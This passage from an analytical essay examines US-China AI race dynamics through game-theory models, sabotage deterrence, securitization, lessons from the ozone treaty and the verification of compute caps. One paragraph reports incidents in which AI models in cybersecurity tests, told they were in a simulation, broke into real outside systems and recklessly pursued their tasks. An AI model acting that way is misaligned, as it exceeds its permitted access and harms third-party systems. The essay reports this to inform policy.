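Tan's argument is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the other side waits, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the payoff table, where D also makes no difference. Katzke and Futerman ask whether both sides could agree to wait. They and Tan therefore disagree mainly about whether the race has gone too far for such an agreement. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, there may still be time.

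Tan's result also depends on the assumption that holding back does not reduce the danger from a rival's AI. In the payoff example, one racer alone causes the full loss. If a second racer added more than 1 + 5k to that loss, each side would do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. In their model, a state that races has a better chance of winning but a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it does. A state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. They measure the cost of disaster against the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these results:

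| Cost of disaster, where a safe win is worth 1 | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

These figures assume that a small lead in capability matters a great deal. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is far ahead, it pauses at every level of cost, but the follower keeps racing unless the cost exceeds about 4.2, because it has more to gain from cutting corners. On this model, China would be harder to persuade than the United States, although China is the one publicly asking for restraint.

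Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that a large enough danger can rule out racing. It models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. The risk begins when the best AI gets ahead of safety research, and the leading firm can reduce it by stopping until the research catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, the first deployment ends the game.

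The danger does not have to be very large for both firms to be better off slowing down together. Suppose their profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half that rate. Slowing to match it would reduce their growth by 2 percentage points, which is worthwhile if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 2 per cent a year. Whether they actually slow down also depends on what each expects the other to do.

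Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, so governments could help by paying for more of it, even without a treaty. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety research is nearly as fast as AI development. They think their results may apply to the United States and China, but the firms in their model both profit when they advance equally, and military rivals may not.

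### What rivals know about each other

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of an AI race. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won expresses an enmity close to 1.

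Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their ability can vary by up to twice as much as they could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither knows how able either team is, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own ability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If each knows both teams' abilities, the chance rises to 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With five teams that don't know any team's ability, it is 60 per cent.

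Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other. Information is useful when it helps to enforce restraint, but it is dangerous if a rival can only use it to race harder. The American and Chinese incident channel could therefore do some harm if it revealed how capable each side's models were while neither had agreed to any limit.

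### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that did not fear losing control of AI might still hold back if a rival threatened to sabotage its projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this kind of deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states would probably make such threats anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They want to make those threats stable and predictable.

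The proposal has an advantage because a rival can make the threat of sabotage credible to officials who dismiss warnings about loss of control. In the payoff example without D, if successful sabotage leaves both sides with 1, a state with k = 0 is deterred when it expects sabotage to work more than half the time, while a state with k = 1 has to expect it to work more than 78 per cent of the time.

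The threat of sabotage would deter rivals only under demanding conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, as well as the ability and the will to act when someone crosses them. Laboratories would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not enough to keep out a rival government. *Refining MAIM*, from the American research institute MIRI, identifies another key assumption, that states can detect some level of progress and stop it before AI becomes smarter than people. Red lines would also be hard to draw because companies train very large models for ordinary commercial reasons.

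*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that sabotage could escalate into war. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A government would be unlikely to risk those unless it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Deterrence therefore still requires governments to share a belief about how powerful AI will be, even though they don't have to agree about loss of control.

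### What governments believe about the danger

Since 2023, governments have said more about losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues point to that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and to the government safety institutes that followed. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Xi has made a similar appeal. None of these statements shows how much advantage a government would give up to reduce the danger.

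The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is more informative because it compares the two risks and treats moving too slowly as worse than "imperfect alignment". It concerns the military use of commercial models, so officials could still take a different view of superintelligence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests why a government might lean this way: domination by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a future one.

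Trump seems confident that the United States can manage AI. According to the headline of a September 2026 New York Times report cited by Rendall and colleagues, he said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in the technology. Such confidence can remove the motive to cooperate that a shared danger would otherwise create. Suppose a government thinks its own racing would reduce each side's payoff by 1, while its rival's would reduce it by 10. With k = 0, the government values racing alone at 4 and restraint at 3, so it races.

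Fear of a rival's carelessness can even be a reason to go faster. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, getting there first is worth an extra 20 to it. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that it grows with the size of the disaster. By Tan's account, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing this way.

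A single sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington puts D at 1 and Beijing puts it at 10, and neither cares about the gap. Washington races because it values racing alone at 4. Beijing then expects −10 if it holds back and −9 if it races, so it races too, despite its fears. If Beijing did care about the gap, at k = 1, about a one-in-three chance that Washington was sceptical would be enough to make it race. Both Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues leave such disagreements out of their models and say that including them could change the results. In these models, a shared belief in the danger restrains rivals, and a real danger that one side dismissed would not have the same effect.

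Accidents could bring those beliefs closer together. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

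These incidents are good evidence that leading developers do not fully control their models, especially as Anthropic was criticising its own product. They are much weaker evidence that a future system would escape control for good. A worried official could treat them as an early warning, while a confident one could blame the configuration error and tell the laboratories to fix it. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the race, because the prize would be as large as before. But in Tan's model, an accident cannot change what officials believe about their own laboratories, and that may be the most useful effect an accident could have.

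### How experts narrowed the disagreement over ozone

Governments in 1987 also had to act before the danger was confirmed, but they had less room to disagree about it because modellers had compared their results at Würzburg. Even the president's economists, who were sceptical at first, came to see large benefits in cuts.

AI researchers disagree much more. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues report typical median forecasts of around 5 per cent for extinction itself. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, D is 5 at a 5 per cent chance and 10 at a 10 per cent chance. The threshold at k = 1 is 7, so two governments could both rely on reputable experts and still reach opposite decisions.

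Ozone depletion also offered no saviour premium, because a tonne of CFC-12 did the same damage whichever country released it, and no government could argue that its own emissions were the safe ones. Each tonne a country cut also did some good even if others kept emitting, so the treaty could begin with modest cuts and incomplete membership. With AI, one country racing to superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster for everyone.

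The nearest equivalent to Würzburg would be for American and Chinese experts to run the same tests on their own countries' models and compare how often the models escaped control. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could be a first step. But comparing these results could give away military secrets, which comparing ozone models did not, because a test of whether a model can break out of a secure network also measures how well it could break into one.

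## How treating AI as a security matter changes who decides

If American and Chinese experts compared how often their models escaped control, someone would first have to decide which results were scientific findings and which were military secrets. Health and defence officials would probably decide this differently. Which of them gets to decide depends partly on how political leaders describe the danger.

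### When a danger becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of this process, which they call securitization, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something threatens the survival of the state or of another thing people value. If a legislature, the public or another audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures, such as keeping information secret or skipping the usual debate. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only tried to securitize the issue.

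As Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise the theory in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, security is a status that people give to an issue, not an objective condition. Most political issues are never given that status. Governments spend heavily on schools and argue about them every year without anybody claiming that the country's survival is at stake. An issue can become a security matter even when the threat isn't real. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. A real danger can also be left to health officials for decades without being treated as a security matter.

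Later scholars added that governments can turn an issue into a security matter through routine work such as surveillance and paperwork, without a dramatic speech. Export licences for AI chips fit this description well.

### Ozone loss as a health problem

American officials treated ozone loss mainly as a cause of skin cancer. Documents published by the National Security Archive include an estimate by the president's economists that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut in CFCs would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. Officials could easily have declared an emergency over so many deaths, but the economists compared the value of the lives saved with the cost to industry, and assessed the further cut separately. A government that feared for its survival would be unlikely to ask whether the further cut was worth its cost.

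The Domestic Policy Council took charge because a treaty on CFCs would require new regulations at home. This gave the Interior and Commerce departments a say, and they resisted the treaty, so civilian control did not make agreement easy. But it also made the Defense Department just one of many agencies with a say, and it did not get the exception it wanted for CFC-113.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 had already put the problem in these terms. The text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990) bases protective measures on "relevant scientific and technical considerations". It defines the harm as damage to human health and to ecosystems, including managed ones, which covers crops. LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, notes that members agreed to cooperate through observation, research and information exchange.

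The White House did classify the memo recording Reagan's decisions, and it tried to keep the cabinet's quarrel out of the press. But it was hiding a political dispute, and scientists could still compare their measurements and models with colleagues abroad.

### Ozone loss as a weapon

Governments could have described ozone loss as a security matter, because an arms-control treaty already covered it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss the danger of armed forces modifying the environment. By August 1975 they had submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The resulting convention, ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and now has 78 members.

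ENMOD forbids its members from deliberately manipulating natural processes to harm one another, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. They also listed effects that such manipulation could have, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the ozone layer.

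The ozone hole easily passes both tests, since it covers millions of square kilometres and lasts for months. But the convention bans hostile use, and nobody released CFCs to hurt another country. Their makers therefore did not break the convention, and it would not have closed any CFC factories.

If diplomats in 1987 had treated ozone loss as a form of attack, they would have argued about who was harming whom. The United States and the European Community, as the largest producers of CFCs, would have been the main suspects. Under ENMOD, the treaty that bans environmental modification as a weapon, complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto then. The ozone treaty instead has a committee that tries to help countries that miss their targets.

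A politician who called a rival's CFCs a threat would not have been very convincing. CFCs make a poor weapon because they spread around the whole planet and harm the country that releases them. The same accusation about a rival's AI is more credible, because an attacker can use a hacking model against one country and spare another.

### How AI became a race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the field by 2030. Technology companies soon found these fears useful. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter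 export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the October 2022 controls partly to safety researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022, attention shifted from misuse in general to China.

By 2025 senior officials were describing AI competition as a matter of survival. Vice President JD Vance said that if the United States paused AI development for safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved" to AI mediated by the People's Republic of China. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he warned in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance.

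American politicians and advisers have used the race to argue for very different things. These examples come from Rendall and colleagues, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, and Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*:

| Date | Speaker | Measure that the race was said to require |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | A programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI |
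| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | Lighter rules for AI developers than Europe's |
| May 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Faster use of AI in military systems |

The Biden administration had used the same rivalry to justify withholding chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that the open secret in Washington is to "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

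So far, treating AI as a security matter has given more weight to security arguments than to security officials, though neither always prevails. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws called it important in the race against China, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when Trump let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. The Treasury leads the talks with Beijing, and the Commerce Department licenses chips.

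Treating AI as a security matter has also reduced openness. The Cairo Review reports that leading American companies and the government are moving towards closed development, which makes it harder even for allies to judge how close anyone is to AGI. China's official language is less explicit about a race, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* points out, but its conduct can be just as guarded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Those leaders would be among the people needed at an AI version of the Würzburg meeting, where modellers compared their ozone forecasts.

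### Whether the race exists

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a US-China race to dominate the world through AI started out as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In his view, the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

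The Transformer article, written by one of his co-authors, gives evidence for this view. China's AI Plus programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the country's current five-year plan says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. The article also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

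Published plans are weak evidence of what a secretive government is doing. The absence of a large, centralised computing project is better evidence, because such a project would be hard to hide. American companies profit from fear of China, but the fear may still be justified.

Arbel and Tokson also object that an AI race has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but a lead in AI lasts only until others catch up. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that letting a model reason for longer before it answered would work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself might produce a more lasting lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit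 it.

Others reply that the competition is real even if the popular picture of it is wrong. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into national security organisations, spread it through the economy and shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also calls the competition real but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI will win permanently.

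These positions are closer than they sound. Kahl and Mitre also reject the idea of a single sprint to AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is compatible with China having military plans for AI. The United States and China compete to use and sell AI, but there is little evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence. It could start if it concluded that the United States was doing so. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country's investment may convince the other that the race is real.

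### What governments mean by safety

Guo and Zhang studied AI laws, orders and strategies from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, and mapped which terms tended to appear within 15 words of each other. In the American texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and in the European ones with "health". The most connected term in the Chinese texts was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most strongly associated with "stability".

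The American result seems far from talk of enslavement. This may reflect the choice of documents, which included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Counting neighbouring words also cannot show whether an audience accepted that there was a threat.

The study points to a practical problem for negotiators. If the two governments signed a promise to make AI safe, American officials might expect reliable software, while Chinese officials might expect controls on content that could disturb social order. The ozone negotiators had less room for this kind of misunderstanding because they could write their limits in tonnes.

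### Whether security talk blocks agreement

There is some direct evidence that talk of a race makes cooperation harder. America's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, just as an international AI conference was starting in Shanghai. Transformer reports that, according to one Chinese participant, the plan's opening claim of a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. In spring 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

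Yet Bessent later led the talks that produced the incident channel in September. Security fears about the Mythos model even helped to start those talks. The Cairo Review's 2025 prediction that American policy would keep blocking progress on international AI safety now looks too strong.

McNamara (2024) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that comparing AI to an arms race intensifies the competition, but also alerts leaders to the dangers and reminds them that Cold War rivals agreed to reduce their weapons. The superpowers submitted identical drafts of ENMOD only 13 months after agreeing to talk, but the treaty is a weak precedent because neither side had to give up a weapon it relied on.

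A government that sees an emergency can also impose strict limits quickly. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls in 2022 without a vote in Congress, at a heavy cost to American companies. In principle, a president could use similar powers to carry out an agreement with China.

When AI is treated as a security matter, the harm to domestic regulation may matter more than the harm to diplomacy. In 1987 the prospect of strict rules at home made the ozone treaty attractive. Fear of China weakens that kind of pressure. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so the campaign may not have been decisive. Still, a president who faces no rules at home has less reason to seek a treaty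 that would impose them on everyone.

### Whether the threat is the rival or the technology

How governments respond to AI depends largely on what leaders say the threat is. If they say it is China, the obvious response is to move faster and deny China the means to keep up. A limit on both the United States and China then looks like a concession, and a Chinese offer of restraint looks like a trick. The same limit protects both countries if the threat is AI that nobody can control, because an American laboratory can then be as dangerous as a Chinese one. The British prime minister's warning about self-improving AI presented the threat this way.

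Treating the technology as the threat therefore favours a treaty, but people can easily shift to treating a rival country as the threat. The idea of controlling computing power was first meant to prevent misuse by anyone, then became a way to hold back China. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, warned that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now wants tighter controls on chips for China. The Cairo Review presents this as a reversal, though someone who feared both an AI race and a Chinese victory could consistently hold both views.

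Warnings about AI can also backfire. An official who hears that AI could overpower every government may decide to get it first, especially if they trust American laboratories more than Chinese ones. Such warnings encourage agreement only when leaders believe that their own country's AI could harm their own people. In the ozone case, Reagan's economists readily accepted that American CFCs could harm Americans, because the United States was one of the largest producers and the deaths they counted were American.

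## What a treaty must do when the thing it limits is militarily useful

In May 1987 guidance, the State Department distinguished arms control treaties from others, in which states traditionally trusted each other to keep their word. American officials could accept an ozone treaty without regular inspections because failing to detect a CFC plant would not have endangered the United States.

Premise 5, that limiting AI is an arms control problem, is true of a limit on the AI that the United States and China may build, but not of a channel for exchanging warnings. A limit on AI differs from the ozone treaty in two ways. First, a state cannot rely on its rival's own reports, because it needs to discover a violation before the rival can use the results. Second, the inspections it asks for may reveal information that would help it in a war.

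Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit militarily useful weapons, and political scientists have three main accounts of when they can. Several draft treaties would cap the largest AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models, so such a cap is a good test of these accounts.

### Military value against horror

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, ask first whether states want a limit and then whether it is feasible. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. It can be horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than poison gas, but most governments have given up gas while the nuclear powers keep their warheads, which are worth much more to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the American think tank CNAS, ranks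 military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit.

A treaty's feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it and check that others do, and how many countries have to agree. A rule of "no AI" would fail at once because people disagree about what counts as AI. A cap on training compute is much more feasible because it is a number, few countries could exceed it, and the chips are physical objects. Lamberth and Scharre add that restricting large-scale computing could work even if some chips leaked out, because a violator would need a great many.

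The cap does worse when judged by whether states want a cap at all. Both governments expect AI to be valuable, and no disaster has yet made it seem horrible. Lamberth and Scharre note that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it. That opportunity is shrinking because the Pentagon wants to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

Their account explains past treaties better than it predicts new ones, because horror and usefulness can't be measured on a common scale. The more useful a weapon is, the more a state wants to keep its own, but also the more it wants its rival to have none.

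### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that military value alone does not rule out a limit. Arming is expensive, so rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome an arms race would produce. If they could watch each other perfectly and learned nothing else by doing so, they could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state that saw its rival start to cheat could respond just as it would have without a deal.

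But inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

An agreement therefore has to satisfy two thresholds:

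- **A floor on transparency.** Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **A ceiling set by security.** Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

If the floor is higher than the ceiling, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 to a state and being caught costs it 5. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 67 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting side, and that the secrets it learns increase in step with the chance of detection. If inspections thorough enough to catch every violation would reveal secrets worth 6, the inspecting side will keep the agreement only while the chance of detection is 50 per cent or less. The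 table shows what happens when inspections reveal less, or when cheating is worth more:

| Value of the secrets that full inspection reveals | Ceiling on detection | If cheating is worth 10 (floor of 67%) | If cheating is worth 20 (floor of 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | No agreement | No agreement |
| 4 | 75% | 67–75% works | No agreement |
| 3 | 100% | 67–100% works | 80–100% works |

A treaty needs more thorough inspections if cheating would succeed quickly, bring a large advantage or look like something the treaty allows. It needs less thorough ones if a small violation would not matter much. For example, a ban on nuclear weapons requires more thorough inspections than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would matter more under a ban. States will accept less inspection if inspectors have to enter places that hold other secrets. The ozone treaty needed little inspection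 and states could have accepted a lot, since a hidden CFC plant posed no military threat and an inspector could have learned little of military use there.

Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a cost that both sides would like to avoid, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out any civilian benefits lost under an agreement. A cap on AI training would give up such benefits, because companies train frontier models to make money. Even perfect inspections would therefore not guarantee an agreement. The two governments would also have to believe that unlimited training was dangerous or wasteful enough to justify the loss.

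### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, help to explain why the floor and the ceiling differ between technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, they see more unrelated secrets while they look. Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

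| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Some prospects if inspections are limited, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Some prospects if inspections are intrusive, as with nuclear fuel | Worst prospects, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". They expect AI to fall into it because AI has many uses, and an inspector might have to examine a system's inner workings to find out whether it had a military purpose. They suggest that states try to regulate what AI systems do instead of who may have them, but recognise that other states would then discover a violation only after it had done its damage.

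Halon would have looked nearly as unpromising on these tests, because soldiers and civilians both widely used the same gas. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by limiting all production, so nobody had to find out what each tonne was for.

A cap on every large training run would work in the same way, because inspectors would need to know how big a run was but not whether it had a military purpose. Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic about this limit. But the cap would also restrict civilian companies. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. A universal cap also would not protect the unrelated secrets, since inspectors would still have to monitor data centres full of other people's work.

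### Whether inspectors could count the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verifying an AI agreement into three jobs. Inspectors have to monitor what known data centres are doing, track new chips from the factory into those data centres, and find undeclared chips.

The optimists' case is strongest for new chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to its destination. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

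Existing chips are harder to trace, but Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments should be able to trace more, since they have intelligence agencies and a treaty could require declarations.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that an AI agreement can rely on controlling chips the way nuclear agreements rely on controlling uranium. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips themselves. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips a capable model needs.

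The smuggling is weaker evidence than it seems, because it took place under export controls that China had never accepted. Under a treaty, China would have promised to help track chips, though it might break that promise. Chinese chip factories are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, so China would have to let inspectors into an industry it is building partly to escape American pressure.

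Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, which would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000.

Larger clusters are easier for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a cluster's size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre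 container. These figures are for clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

A large AI cluster is probably easier to find than a hidden CFC plant was in 1987, but missing one would matter more.

### How quickly cheating would pay off

Whether a small hidden cluster matters depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits on the total number of calculations in a training run. The lowest is 10²⁴, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, which is a reasonable rate for an H100, a secret training run would reach the cap in roughly these times:

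| Cap on calculations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A high cap is much easier to check than a low one, but it allows more dangerous models. Under the highest cap, a cheater would need a very large cluster to exceed the limit within a useful time, and inspectors would have months to find it. Under the lowest, a cluster in a building that looked like a supermarket from above could exceed the limit in a month.

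The cap would also have to fall over time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁷ calculations today, an equally capable one would need only 10²⁴ in seven and a half years. The rate may differ for frontier models, but the computing they need for a given capability is likely to fall too. The ozone treaty's limits also tightened, but not because each tonne of CFC was becoming more destructive.

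Cheats could also avoid using one large cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may let a developer combine many small clusters for a single run. Some gains need no new training, because a finished model can often solve harder problems when given more computing power to reason for longer.

A state benefits from cheating only once it can use the model, but inspectors need to act before then. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, they have learned of it too late to give a warning. A rival can destroy a missile it discovers late, but it cannot be sure of destroying every copy of a model. Annual visits would be of little use against a run that takes a month, so known data centres would need continuous monitoring.

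The floor could be lower than all this implies if Horowitz and Kahn are right. They object to treating AI like nuclear technology because even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A secret run slightly above the cap would then bring only a slight advantage, and the treaty could still work if inspectors missed it. This would no longer hold if a small lead could quickly grow into a decisive one.

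### What else inspectors would learn

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check that a run was as small as its owner said, a monitor might ask how many chips the data centre had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were calculating. The answers could also reveal how fast the monitored country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its supplies were short, which sites worked for its armed forces and how a leading laboratory trained its models.

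Even a little information can reveal a lot when combined with other sources. A series of monthly totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The same totals, together with satellite images and job advertisements, might also show when the next model is due. A government would have to consider what better AI could infer from these records in ten years.

Inspectors could learn less by staying outside the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions measuring its electricity use, heat and network traffic from the perimeter. These measurements give only clues, since a legal use of the chips might draw as much power as an illegal one. The draft would also let inspectors restrict how fast chips exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange a lot of data, so a restriction could leave them able to run existing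 models but poor at training new ones.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would let inspectors check a data centre's traffic without reading it. It would work in four steps:

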